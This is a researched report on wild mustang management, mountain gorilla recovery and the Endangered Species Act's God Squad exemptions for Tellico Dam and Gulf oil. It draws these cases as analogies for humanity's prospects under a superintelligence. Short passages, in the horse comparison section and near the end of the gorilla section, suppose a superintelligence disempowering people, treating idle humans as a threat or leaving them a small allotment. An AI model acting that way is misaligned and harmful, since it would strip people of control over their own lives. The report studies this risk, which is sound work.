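Most of the herds live on land run by the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency that also leases grazing to ranchers. For each area, the Bureau sets an "appropriate management level", a target range for the number of animals, after allowing for livestock, wildlife and other uses. The Act that protects the horses also requires the Bureau to "immediately remove excess animals" when it finds too many and decides that it needs to act. Safari Club International's *Summer 2026 Wild Horses* (2026) reprints the passage.

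The Bureau of Land Management's *Program Data* gives these figures for horses and burros together:

| | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| On the range | 85,466 | March 2026 |
| Upper limit of the target | 25,592 | March 2026 |
| In holding | 58,025 | May 2026 |
| Removed from the range | 7,853 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Adopted | 4,330 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Sold | 3,718 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Fertility treatments | 921 | Fiscal year 2025 |
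| Total spending | $153 million | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Spending on holding | $101 million | Fiscal year 2024 |

Contractors usually round up horses by driving them into corrals with helicopters, and some horses die. In July 2026 a round-up in the Callaghan Complex in Nevada caught more than 2,000 horses and killed eleven, according to *America's Wild Horse Program Is Broken. Bureaucracy Keeps It That Way* (2026), an opinion piece by campaigners in PJ Media. The Bureau of Land Management offers captured horses for adoption and keeps legal title for the first year, while it checks on their care. It sells some of the others. The rest go to corrals or long-term pastures, where they may stay until they die.

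Holding takes two-thirds of the budget because a healthy horse can live for decades. Boise State Public Radio's *BLM announces major investment in fertility control for wild horses* (2026) gives daily costs of about $2.35 for a horse on long-term pasture and $6 for one in a corral. Over twenty years, that comes to about $17,000 on pasture or $44,000 in a corral. This difference may explain why published lifetime costs vary so much. PJ Media gives $15,000, while a Nevada congresswoman gave nearly $48,000, including removal, in The Hawk's *Wild horse policy faces scrutiny in US Congress*.

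Removals haven't brought the herds down to the target, because a herd can double in four or five years. The March 2026 estimate was within 723 animals of the 2021 estimate, although the Bureau had removed more than 63,000 in between, according to Return to Freedom's *Wild horse population estimate shows futility of BLM practice of capture* (2026). Return to Freedom and other advocates want the Bureau to rely on contraceptive vaccines, which staff or volunteers can fire from a dart gun. In September 2026 the Bureau announced $30 million for fertility control. It also warned that vaccines can't shrink a herd that is already too large, and that slowing growth would mean treating about 75% of mares every year. Treating that many is difficult when the mares avoid people and are scattered over a million acres.

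### The yearly fight over slaughter

Since a 1978 amendment, the Act has directed the Bureau to destroy excess healthy animals that nobody will adopt. Nearly every year, however, Congress blocks this by attaching a condition to the Interior Department's funding that forbids the Bureau to spend money on killing healthy animals or sending them to slaughter.

President Trump's budget requests for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 both left the condition out. Congress put it back in the final law for 2026, and the House committee kept it in its bill for 2027 (Roll Call, *Congress looks to stop horsing around on wild mustangs and burros*, 2026). In mid-November 2026, Congress had still not settled the 2027 spending bills, and government funding was due to run out on 11 December (Neenan, *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, 2026). A stopgap law would normally carry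 the old conditions forward. Another bill, the SAFE Act, would permanently ban slaughtering horses for human food and exporting them for slaughter, so the protection would no longer depend on an annual vote.

Horses can reach a slaughterhouse even with the condition in force. A 2004 amendment lets the Bureau sell animals that are over ten years old or that adopters have passed over three times. Sales more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Is Trump really ‘selling’ wild horses to slaughterhouses?*, the *New York Times* reported in August 2026 that the Bureau had sold some horses to unvetted buyers for $25 each, while a horse sold for slaughter fetches about $750. Roll Call's summary of the investigation is more cautious about the scale, saying that reporters could indirectly link at least dozens of the horses to the slaughter trade, out of nearly 4,000 sales.

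The Bureau denies sending horses to slaughter and tightened its sale terms in June. Buyers now break the contract if they "recklessly or negligently" pass a horse on to slaughter, and they pay $125 per horse instead of $25 (Return to Freedom, 2026). Even at the new price, a dishonest buyer could make several hundred dollars on each horse. A living mustang has almost no economic use, but a meat buyer will pay for a dead one, so the government has to keep spending money to prevent that sale.

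### What the symbol secured

Wild horses survive on the range, in far larger numbers than the government wants, because Americans see them as a symbol. Their symbolic status has also spared tens of thousands of captured horses that the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act would otherwise have the Bureau of Land Management destroy. Few governments would pay as much to keep a feral animal that the public didn't admire. The species didn't depend on this status for its survival, since millions of people kept horses.

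The horses did not get first claim on the range. In the Callaghan Complex, according to a PJ Media article by campaigners, the Bureau of Land Management limits the horses to a few hundred but leases the same land for 10,000 cattle and sheep. Ecologists agree that too many horses can damage dry grassland, but most of the grass goes to livestock, whose owners pay to graze them there. The campaigners also calculate that the grazing programme loses taxpayers nearly $100 million a year. If they are right, livestock have priority because ranchers have a stake in them and press for it, even though the government loses money on the grazing.

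The Bureau of Land Management can also close an area to horses. In August 2026 it rounded up horses in north-western Colorado, where it estimated that one herd had 1,145 horses against a target of 135 to 235. In the neighbouring West Douglas area its policy was to remove every horse because it judged that the land had too little forage and water, according to its *2026 Piceance-East Douglas/West Douglas Wild Horse Gather* (2026).

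Courts sometimes restrain the Bureau of Land Management. After a wildfire in Oregon in 2026, the Bureau planned to capture all of the estimated 418 horses on Riddle Mountain. A judge limited the round-up to about 140, KLCC reports. She found that the Bureau had not properly studied the effect on the herd's genetic diversity and had judged the loss of forage by eye, which she called "little more than a guess". The Bureau still took some of the horses. About 40% of all the horses and burros in its care now live in holding facilities.

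### How far people resemble horses

Horses never owned property or voted, and they could not organise against the people who replaced them. A person whose labour had become worthless might still own a house, hold shares in the company that made the machines, or vote for a pension. These are large advantages, but they last only while those with the power to override them choose not to. Horses also benefited from being harmless. Farmers had no reason to fear the horses they no longer needed, whereas a new ruler might well see idle humans as a threat.

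The most important difference for the forecast is that people have children without anyone's permission, whereas foals were mostly born when an owner arranged it. Farmers could shrink the horse population just by not breeding more. A superintelligence or an elite that lost interest in people could not expect their numbers to fall the same way unless it also took away what they live on. Mustangs are a closer parallel because they also breed on their own, and the government has responded with capture, confinement and contraception.

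Mustangs owe all their protections to people who vote, sue and give money on their behalf. Humans facing a superintelligence would need it to care about them, or would need allies with some power over it. Powerless people ruled by a human elite might find allies within that elite, as the mustangs did in Congress.

Keeping the mustangs costs each American less than 50 cents a year, which gives some support to the hope that a very rich power would set aside a little for beings it has no use for. But even at that price, the mustangs' admirers have to defend the funding in every budget, and ranchers still use most of the grass.

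## Mountain gorillas and what their recovery depended on

Mountain gorillas are probably the best example of a wild animal that recovered because people admire it, and also the animal in Russell's "gorilla problem". They live in two forests in central Africa. One covers the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) meet. The other, Bwindi, is in south-western Uganda and extends a short way into the DRC.

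Before tourism, the gorillas fitted premise 2 well, since few people had any use for them and many could use their forest. Around 1969 Rwanda gave about 10,000 hectares of its gorilla park to farmers growing pyrethrum, a daisy that contains an insecticide. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) report in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* that people did not traditionally hunt these gorillas for meat. However, snares that poachers set for antelope also caught gorillas. Poachers also harmed gorillas directly, killing adults to capture infants that traders wanted as pets.

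### Counting gorillas

| Census | Virungas | Bwindi |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 | |
| 1981 | 254 | |
| 1989 | 320 | |
| 1997 | | 300 |
| 2003 | 380 | 320 |
| 2006 | | 302 |
| 2010 | 480 | |
| 2011 | | 400 |
| 2015–16 | 604 | |
| 2018 | | 459 |

The usual world total of 1,063 is the sum of the last two counts. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (October 2026) presented it as a new figure, up from about 300 in 1990, but the 300 seems to cover only the Virungas. A press release from Senckenberg, a German research museum, *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), puts the 1980s low for both forests at just under 620, so the total has grown by roughly 70% rather than tripled.

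Uganda began another count in Bwindi in May 2025, and preliminary data show growth, according to an official cited in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). The next Virunga count is overdue because of the pandemic and fighting in the region.

Staff see the *habituated* gorillas, those used to people, nearly every day and know them individually. To count the others in 2015–16, teams of four or five walked the whole Virunga forest twice, along lines about 500 metres apart, and followed fresh trails to the gorillas' nests. Gorillas build a nest every evening and usually defecate in it before leaving, so researchers can identify each animal from the DNA in its dung. Earlier teams relied on nest counts. In 2006 researchers learned from DNA that some Bwindi gorillas build more than one nest a night, and cut their count to 302, as Smithsonian Magazine's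 *How Many Ugandan Mountain Gorillas?* explains.

The teams also miss a lot of gorillas. In the Virungas, the first sweep found 130 unhabituated gorillas and the second found 134. Only 78 turned up in both, so the first sweep had found 58% of the gorillas in the second. If it found the same share of all the unhabituated gorillas, there were about 223 of them. In *Estimating abundance and growth rates in a wild mountain gorilla population*, Granjon, Robbins and colleagues (2020) got 221 from a model based on this idea, and 251 from one that allowed for teams missing whole groups. Adding the 418 habituated gorillas gives 639 to 669, compared with the 604 the teams definitely found. The figure of 1,063 is a minimum for the same reason.

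Some of the apparent growth could come from better searching. Hickey, Uzabaho and colleagues (2019), in *Bwindi-Sarambwe 2018 Surveys*, concluded that the Bwindi gorillas had increased because they found at least 459 in 2018, compared with 400 in 2011 even after corrections for missed animals. But The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* warns that a more thorough search finds more gorillas even if the population has not grown. Roy (2014) gave a range of 398 to 487 for 2011, which includes 459, so these two counts can't show whether the population grew. The evidence of growth is much better for the habituated groups in the Virungas, where staff recorded 188 births and 83 deaths between 2010 and 2016.

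### Guards and vets

Robbins and colleagues compared habituated and unhabituated gorillas in the Virungas from 1967 to 2008. Both lived in parks with more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over twenty times the global average, and patrols removed more than 1,500 snares a year. By the end of the period, each habituated group also had its own guards throughout the day and vets who treated life-threatening wounds and illnesses. After adjusting for gorillas that moved between the two populations, Robbins and colleagues found that habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while the others declined by 0.7%.

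Vets treated habituated gorillas 112 times. If every treated gorilla would have died without care, growth without the vets would have been 2.2% a year, so the vets account for at most 40% of the gap in growth between the two populations. Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the rest to the guards, who kept poachers away.

They reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes. Among the habituated gorillas, females in areas with more food did not breed noticeably better, and simulations suggested that chance alone would shift the growth rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. But the gorillas were not randomly assigned to the two populations, which lived in different places. In the 2015–16 census, 11 of the 13 unhabituated groups were in the Congo, while most habituated groups lived wholly or partly in Rwanda. The difference between guarded and unguarded gorillas may therefore partly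 reflect the difference between Rwanda and the Congo, which was at war.

The apparent decline of the unhabituated gorillas is also uncertain, because it assumes that the old sweeps missed about the same share of them each time. For 2010 to 2016, Granjon and colleagues estimated growth of 4.4% a year in the monitored groups and either 0.5% or 1.1% among the unhabituated gorillas, depending on the model. The uncertainty ranges for both of the lower estimates include zero, and the wider one goes as high as 4.4%. Daily care very probably helped, but the population without it may have been stable or growing slowly. It also gained 39 gorillas from the monitored groups and lost only two to them.

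### What tourists and donors pay for

In the late 1970s Rwandan officials were considering clearing another 5,000 hectares of the park for cattle. Two American researchers, Bill Weber and Amy Vedder, argued that tourists would pay more to see gorillas than the cattle would earn, and conservation charities helped start a tourism programme in 1979. By 2008 nearly 20,000 people a year were visiting habituated gorilla groups in Rwanda, and the park service earned about $8 million from these visitors.

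A permit allows a visitor about an hour with one group of gorillas. Rwanda doubled its price to $1,500 in 2017, and Uganda raised its price for foreign visitors to $800 in 2024.

Communities near the parks get a small part of this money. Since 2017 Rwanda has set aside 10% of its park revenue for them, up from 5%. Uganda gives its local communities a fifth of park entry fees but only $10 from each gorilla permit, little more than 1% of the current price. The Ugandan official who spoke to Xinhua said the money helps people see gorillas more as a source of livelihood and less as a threat. In this report's terms, Uganda is trying to give the gorillas use value to their neighbours as well as to tourists.

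Tourism has collapsed twice, which gives some idea of what else supported the recovery. War reached the Virungas in 1990, and the genocide of 1994 stopped gorilla tourism in Rwanda for several years. Staff kept monitoring the gorillas through most of the fighting, and the population still rose from 320 in 1989 to 380 in 2003. Robbins and colleagues say that money from conservation groups was especially important in wartime. They also think the armed factions spared many gorillas because they recognised the value of tourism, so the prospect of future tourism may have protected the gorillas even while no tourists were visiting.

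In March 2020 all three countries closed their gorilla parks to tourists because of Covid-19. Uganda's wildlife authority recorded more than twice as much poaching nationwide between February and May as in the same months of 2019. In June a poacher speared Rafiki, the silverback who led one of Bwindi's tourist groups. The man said he had been hunting smaller animals and had acted in self-defence, and a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison. Rwanda reopened that June and Uganda in September. If the preliminary results from Bwindi are right, the closure did no lasting damage to gorilla numbers there. But it lasted only six months and rangers stayed at work, so it is weak evidence of what governments would do if tourists lost interest for good.

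Existence value also brings in money from distant donors. Someone who "adopts" a gorilla through WWF gets three updates a year and helps pay to train rangers who remove snares. Two charities and a programme at an Ohio zoo paid for the 2018 Bwindi census, according to GVTC (2020), a conservation body shared by the three countries.

The gorillas' use value to tourists depends partly on their aesthetic value, since few people would pay $1,500 to see them if they didn't find them beautiful or moving. Donations and tourism seem to have played different roles. Donors helped set up the tourism and kept people in the field when it failed. Tourism gave poor governments a reason to keep forest on good farmland, which donations alone probably wouldn't have done for forty years.

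Tourism also puts the gorillas at risk of catching human diseases. Vets monitored 17 outbreaks of respiratory illness in the habituated Virunga groups, affecting more than 245 gorillas, and 16 gorillas died of respiratory illness during the study. Nobody knows how many of these infections came from people. Visitors were supposed to stay at least seven metres away, which is difficult in thick vegetation when a gorilla walks towards them. An assessment based on 250 respondents in Rwanda and Uganda found gaps in how staff enforce the visiting rules, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026).

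### A relative with few visitors

Grauer's gorilla and the mountain gorilla are subspecies of the same species, but Grauer's gorilla lives only in the eastern Congo, where few tourists go. Senckenberg reports that its population fell by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. In the same assessment, mountain gorillas score 25% for recovery across their natural range, where 100% would be full recovery. Grauer's gorillas score 15%, even though there are several times as many of them.

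Tourism may not explain the difference, because Grauer's gorillas are spread over a much larger area, most of it affected by two decades or more of war, and miners and militias have hunted them for food. Their numbers are also less certain. The Jane Goodall Institute's *Community-led Conservation Promises Potential Hope for Great Apes in DRC* (2026) describes a study whose estimate was higher than the previous one.

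Kahuzi-Biega, a park in the eastern Congo, shows that tourism alone isn't enough. Tourists were visiting its Grauer's gorillas by the 1970s, but when war came, poachers killed about half the gorillas in its highland sector, including most of the habituated ones. Gorillas that have stopped fearing people are easier to shoot, so habituation without guards can be worse than no habituation. By contrast, Grauer's gorilla numbers have held steady for two decades in the Oku and Nkuba reserves, which local communities manage. Those communities depend on outside support, but they have nothing like Rwanda's tourist trade.

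### The Batwa

Uganda made Bwindi and the nearby Mgahinga forest into national parks in 1991, largely to protect the gorillas, and evicted the Batwa, who had lived for many generations in these forests by hunting and gathering. Rwanda had already pushed Batwa out of the forest on its side of the Virungas. The Batwa had no formal title to the land, and most got little or no compensation. Many became squatters or labourers on other people's farms.

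Farmers had destroyed far more of the forest than the Batwa had, and by most accounts the Batwa did not hunt gorillas. The officials who evicted them wanted an empty forest and had no particular plans for the people in it. The Batwa were in much the same position as the marsh birds, except that the new use of the land was conservation. The officials cared enough about gorillas to protect their habitat, and in doing so they did serious incidental harm to the Batwa who lived there.

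Unlike gorillas, the Batwa could go to court, and in 2021 Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that they were owed redress for the loss of their land. The government appealed. The authorities have let some of them back into Mgahinga as guides on the Batwa Trail, where they show tourists how their families used to live. This work has given them a little use value of their own, but they have not regained the forest.

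Protecting the gorillas has harmed other people too. Those living near the parks lost legal access to much of the firewood and game they had relied on, and gorillas sometimes raid their crops. More than 170 rangers died protecting Virunga National Park in the Congo in the twenty years to 2018, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Rwanda now plans to reforest some of the land it took from its park for farming, and thousands of farming households will have to move.

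### Inside the wall

Mountain gorillas have survived, and many of them get better medical care than any other wild animals. They live in two forests that together cover about 790 square kilometres, roughly the land area of New York City. A stone wall marks the edge of the Rwandan park, and up to 1,000 people per square kilometre live on the other side, according to *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas*.

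A growing population in a fixed space has created new problems. Gorilla Journal's *Carrying Capacity of the Virunga Massif for Mountain Gorillas*, written by the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, reports that until 2006 three large groups lived in the Rwandan area where Fossey worked. They then split, and within a few years there were three times as many groups in an area that had barely grown. Groups met and fought more often, and males killed infants at 4.5 times the earlier rate. These killings explain 57% of the slowdown in population growth there between 2000 and 2017. The Fund has found no sign so far that the gorillas are short of food.

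The gorillas had no say in where the wall went, and they can't move it. People choose which groups to habituate, which takes months or years of following animals that are naturally afraid of humans, and then sell tourists hour-long visits. If a government decided to turn the gorillas' habitat into potato fields, they could do nothing about it. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse without continued protection.

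The gorillas' situation resembles the small allotment that a superintelligence would leave to humans, according to *permanent disempowerment is the baseline*. It shows that a stronger species can keep a weaker one alive for decades at modest cost. But the gorillas got their allotment only after people had taken most of the forest, and they keep it largely because they are worth money to the people who could take it away.

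## When a protected species blocks a project: Tellico Dam and Gulf oil

Unlike mountain gorillas, most endangered animals don't bring in money for the governments that protect them. In the United States, they depend largely on the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Congress explained in the opening section that it wanted to protect them because they had "esthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational, and scientific value to the Nation and its people".

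The list leaves out commercial value, but recreation is a use value, and so, loosely, are education and science. Historical value is close to what Congress had seen in the mustangs two years earlier. None of the six values is intrinsic, because the closing words tie them all to what Americans get from wildlife. The rules in the rest of the Act go further than these reasons, protecting a drab mussel that hardly anyone has heard of as strictly as a whooping crane.

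### What federal agencies must do

The Fish and Wildlife Service decides which land and freshwater species are endangered or threatened, and the National Marine Fisheries Service does the same for most marine species. Endangered and threatened species are both called *listed species*. The Act restricts the *take* of listed animals, which includes harassing, hunting, wounding or killing them. Take also includes harming them, but the meaning of "harm" is disputed.

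Section 7 puts a stricter duty on federal agencies. They must ensure that nothing they carry out, fund or permit is likely to jeopardize the continued existence of a listed species or ruin its designated critical habitat. The duty also affects a lot of private business. An oil company, for example, needs federal leases and permits to drill far offshore.

An agency whose project may harm a listed species has to consult the responsible service, which writes a biological opinion. If the service expects the project to jeopardize the species, it looks for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", a feasible version of the project that serves the same purpose without that risk. An agency that accepts the alternative can go ahead, with the service's permission for a limited amount of accidental harm to the species.

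Nearly every conflict between a project and a protected species ends in consultation. In a 2015 paper, Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li reviewed more than 88,000 Fish and Wildlife Service consultations from 2008 to 2015 and found that the Service had not stopped or extensively altered a single project for jeopardizing a species. Agencies may be planning around listed species from the start, or the Service may be avoiding findings that would cause a fight. The records can't show which, but they suggest that the Endangered Species Act rarely requires anyone to give up very much. Tellico Dam in Tennessee was one of the few conflicts that consultation didn't settle.

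### The snail darter

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and sells electricity, first proposed damming the Little Tennessee River in 1936. By the time Congress authorized the project in 1966, the plan included land for factories, shops and houses beside the new lake. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2017 history, *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, opponents worried about fishing, farmland and Native American religious sites. They first sued in 1971, over TVA's study of the environmental effects.

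In August 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, found an unknown fish in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. The snail darter is about three inches long and eats mostly snails. Nobody fished for it or used it for anything else. It lives in clear, shallow water running over gravel, but the reservoir would be deep and still.

Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that December. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the snail darter in 1975, and concluded the next year that the dam would jeopardize it, because nobody knew of any other population. The dam's opponents now had a much better legal argument, though one observer quoted by the Congressional Research Service thought they would have preferred a bald eagle, a bear or a buffalo. TVA kept building, at times around the clock.

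In January 1977 an appeals court ordered TVA to stop, with about 10% of the work left. The Supreme Court upheld the order 6–3 in *TVA v. Hill* on 15 June 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger found no exception in Section 7 for a nearly finished dam, though he accepted that saving a small fish might seem a strange reason to abandon one on which Congress had spent more than $100 million. In his reading, Congress had decided to give endangered species "the highest of priorities", and the Court should not weigh the darter against the dam again.

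Congress changed the law within five months. It set up the Endangered Species Committee, whose members are the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and someone from each affected state. Five of them can vote to exempt a project from Section 7 if four conditions hold:

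1. The project has no reasonable and prudent alternative.
2. It is in the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action that would conserve the species.
3. It matters to a whole region or to the nation.
4. Neither the agency nor the applicant has already committed resources in a way that rules out the alternatives.

The committee must also make the applicant pay for measures to reduce the damage. People soon nicknamed the committee the God Squad because it could knowingly let a species die out.

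Congress gave the committee 90 days to rule on Tellico, and the dam would be exempt automatically if the committee missed the deadline. On 23 January 1979 the committee unanimously refused the exemption. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. The chairman, Cecil Andrus, said he hated "to see the snail darter get the credit" for stopping a project that made no economic sense in the first place.

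In June 1979, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee offered an amendment to an energy and water spending bill that exempted Tellico from the Act and from other laws. The House accepted it on a voice vote with little discussion. The Senate voted 53 to 45 in July to remove the exemption, then accepted it in September by 48 to 44. President Carter signed the bill, expressing regret about the dam, and TVA closed the gates on 29 November.

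The fish survived anyway. Biologists had moved some darters to other rivers before the valley flooded, and others later turned up elsewhere. By 1984 there were small populations at nine places in the Tennessee River system, and the Fish and Wildlife Service reclassified the species from endangered to threatened. It took the darter off the list in 2022. In National Parks Traveler's *The God Squad*, Jane Davenport, a lawyer for the charity Defenders of Wildlife, credits the conservation work done under the Act, "no thanks to Congress". She has a point, since Congress accepted a serious risk of extinction when it voted, before anyone knew about the other wild populations.

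The snail darter may not have been a species at all. In 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues compared its DNA and anatomy with those of related fish and concluded in *Current Biology* that it is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which also lives west of the Mississippi. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued the darter's case in the Supreme Court, disagrees, and biologists often differ over where one species ends and another begins. Even if the finding had been known at the time, the 1973 Act might still have blocked the dam, because it also allowed officials to list a separate breeding group within a species. But if the finding is right, the country stood to lose one population of a fish that also lived in Arkansas, rather than a whole species.

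### The committee's four votes

The committee has voted on four projects in 47 years.

| Date | Project | Species at risk | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused, unanimous | Congress exempted the dam that September |
| 23 January 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Exempted, unanimous | The exemption took effect, with limits on water use and a $7.5 million habitat fund |
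| 14 May 1992 | 13 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Exempted, 5–2 | The agency withdrew its request in 1993, and later the sales |
| 31 March 2026 | Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale and other listed species | Exempted, unanimous | In force, with a case pending |

Reporters gave different totals in 2026, mostly because they counted different things. Nilsen's CNN report, *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, correctly called the Gulf decision the fourth vote, and the Texas Observer's *How Trump’s ‘God Squad’ Could Devastate Endangered Species Along Texas’ Gulf Coast* (2026) correctly called it the third exemption. An NPR report, KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026), counted three meetings and one exemption that had taken effect. That is correct if one excludes the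 new vote and includes a December 1978 meeting at which the committee only began its work on the two dams. A law firm's note on Mondaq (2026) gives four earlier meetings, one more than the Congressional Research Service's chronology lists.

The two earlier exemptions were narrow. In the Grayrocks case, the committee mostly ratified a settlement that the dam's builders had already reached with Nebraska and two conservation groups. In the owl case, the Bureau of Land Management asked to exempt 44 timber sales. The interior secretary persuaded the committee to drop 31 of them, some because they had alternatives and others because they weren't important enough to the region.

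Three more applicants gave up before a vote. One company wanted to build an oil refinery on the Maine coast, near bald eagles and whales. Another wanted a barge dock on the Ohio River, in the habitat of an endangered mussel, but sent nobody to the preliminary conference. In Florida, an engineer applied to dredge a channel that manatees used, and the river authority he worked for disowned the application.

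The Congressional Research Service suggests several reasons why so few people apply. The process can take 280 days, and the applicant may have to pay for conservation measures for as long as the project lasts. The species also stays on the list, so officials may have to be stricter with everyone else who affects it. People also don't like to publicly support an extinction, even of an ugly animal.

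### Fifty-one whales

Rice's whale lives only in the Gulf of Mexico, which the US government now calls the Gulf of America. Scientists recognised it as a separate species in 2021, and a federal assessment the following year estimated that 51 were left. The whales dive deep to feed, and at night they rest near the surface, where ships can hit them.

The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 killed about 17% of Rice's whales, according to a federal study that Nilsen cites. NPR reports a decline of as much as 22% and says the oil covered about half of their habitat.

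In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service wrote a biological opinion on all federally regulated oil and gas work in the Gulf. A federal court in Maryland threw it out in 2024, finding that the Service had underestimated the risk of spills and of ships hitting whales. The Service issued a new opinion in May 2025, and again concluded that the work was likely to jeopardize Rice's whale, this time because of ship strikes. It also found a reasonable and prudent alternative, under which companies would develop technology to help crews avoid whales, slow their boats near the whales' habitat and keep their distance from any whale they saw.

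Within hours, environmental groups sued in Maryland, arguing that the new opinion protected the whale too little, and Louisiana and the oil industry sued in a Louisiana court to loosen its protections. Louisiana and the industry won in January 2026. The judge sent the opinion back for revision but left it in force, so drilling continued.

### The security clause

An exemption would have been hard to justify under the ordinary test because the Service had identified an alternative. The government instead used Section 7(j), a clause from the 1978 amendment that nobody had invoked before. It requires the committee to grant an exemption if the secretary of defense finds that national security requires one. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that Congress didn't define national security or specify what the finding must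 contain.

In January 2026 the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, told the Pentagon that lawsuits were threatening oil production. On 13 March Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent the finding to Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, and asked him to convene the committee, which Burgum chairs. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, tried to have the meeting postponed, but a judge refused, Newsday reported. On 31 March the six federal members voted unanimously for the exemption at a live-streamed meeting that lasted about 15 minutes, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas industry secures Endangered Species Act exemption in Gulf of Mexico*.

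The committee's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), exempts the agencies that regulate Gulf oil from the entire Section 7 duty and lifts the Act's ban on take for the activities it covers. The committee reasoned that none of the ordinary conditions apply once the defense secretary has made a finding, so it didn't ask whether there was an alternative. Earlier votes each concerned a named dam or a set of timber sales, but this one covers an entire industry. It applies to existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and work on a lease can continue for 40 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

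The whale keeps some protection on paper. The committee treated the existing safeguards as part of the oil activity it was exempting, and wrote that companies and agencies would continue to carry them out. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026) finds it unclear whether anyone can enforce these safeguards. Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises offshore operators, told them in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas* (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) that they could no longer be held to measures based only on the Act's ban on take. It also warned that the Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies, and that no committee can waive that law wholesale.

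### The price of a shutdown and the price of slower boats

Hegseth's finding (Department of War, 2026) is mostly about oil supply. The Gulf produces about two million barrels a day, 15% of American crude, and seven refineries in the region supply fuel for 85 military bases. If a court cancelled the biological opinion, regulators could not approve new work, and existing operators would lose their protection against prosecution for accidental take. Government forecasters estimated that losing Gulf crude would raise petrol prices in 2027 by 16 to 21%. Russia and Iran would also earn more from their oil. The United States was by then at war with Iran, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping.

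Shutting down Gulf oil production would have these severe consequences, and two million barrels a day would be hard to replace, but saving the whale did not require a shutdown. The Service had asked for slower boats and better ways of spotting whales. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represented some of the plaintiffs, says in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the Act had never caused officials to refuse a drilling permit or reject a development plan in the Gulf.

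The dispute is therefore about how likely a shutdown was. When the Maryland court threw out the 2020 opinion, it delayed the effect of its order until the Service had written a new one, and production never stopped. Pat Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the exemption provision, called the threat speculation and told Nilsen that the bar should be something like the Act impeding active military operations. Hegseth answers that he doesn't have to wait for a shutdown, because a long court fight discourages investment even if drilling continues. This is plausible, but his evidence was thin, consisting mainly of a trade-press article and statements by oil companies that were defending the permits in court.

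Hegseth also wrote that the exemption would "not materially increase the risk to protected species", because the safeguards would remain. If they do, and companies keep to them, the exemption would harm the whale fairly little and mainly end lawsuits. The plaintiffs expect some companies to stop slowing down once nobody can force them to. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby, replies that its members have long protected wildlife and will continue to. It also says it didn't ask for the exemption. NPR found that energy companies had spent more than $8 million since October 2025 on lobbying about the Act, permitting and Rice's whale in particular.

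### In court

In late June 2026, Judge Deborah Boardman dismissed the environmental groups' suit against the 2025 opinion as moot, meaning that a decision could no longer make any practical difference (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The government had argued that the opinion lost its legal force when the committee exempted the activity it covered. The groups had sued to get more protection for the whale, and Hegseth had cited their suit as a reason for the exemption that ended it.

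Three other suits challenged the exemption itself. The federal district court in Washington dismissed them on 16, 20 and 23 November (RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026)). It held that only a federal appeals court may review the committee's decisions, and did not rule on whether the security finding was sound. The groups have 60 days to appeal.

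One case is already before the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana. The court combined petitions for review from environmental groups and oil interests. The environmental groups then withdrew theirs, and the court denied the Center for Biological Diversity's request to join the case. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the judges will hear argument on 6 January 2027 over whether the committee can make protective measures a condition of an exemption. If the oil interests win, the whale could lose the safeguards Hegseth relied on when he wrote that the risk would hardly rise.

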